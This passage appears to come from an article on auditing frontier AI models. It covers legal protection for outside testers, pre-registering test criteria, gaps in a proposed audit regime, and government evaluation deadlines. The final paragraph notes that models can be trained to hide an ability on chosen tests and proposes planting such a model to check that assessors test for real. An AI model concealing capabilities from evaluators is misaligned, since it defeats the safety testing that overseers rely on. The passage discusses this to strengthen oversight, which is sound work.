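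Protecting outsiders would also improve developers' own testing. If outsiders found 90% of the missed abilities instead of half, a developer would have to lose only about 19 from exposure, rather than 33. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to auditors that follow established good practice, so that it doesn't also excuse careless work.

Officials could also try to define a thorough test in advance, but Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid rules encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a lenient auditor. They suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, which would make it harder to interpret an unclear result favourably afterwards. Auditors should still be free to choose their methods and investigate unexpected problems. They should also check that the model they tested is the one the company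 uses.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the auditor would mainly check whether a developer had met official safety requirements and followed its own safety framework. This could reward companies for promising little. A company that promised three easy tests and ran them all would get a perfect report, while one that promised 30 hard tests and ran 28 would not. Khan adds that the audit wouldn't cover what the company had cut from its public safety report, and suggests filing an uncut version with a regulator.

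The same proposal would require a government evaluation before the release of the most capable models, but a developer could release its model anyway if the government missed its deadline. A developer that expected a bad result might therefore provide access late or answer questions slowly. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Officials could also start counting the time only when the evaluators had everything they needed.

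A more direct way to catch tests done only for show is to give the testers a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Researchers can already train a model to hide an ability on chosen tests. A government could secretly include such a model among the real ones an assessor examines, and pay the assessor only if it found the hidden ability. An assessor that tested only for show would miss it. But if the hidden ability was easier to find than those in real models, a poor assessor could still pass.
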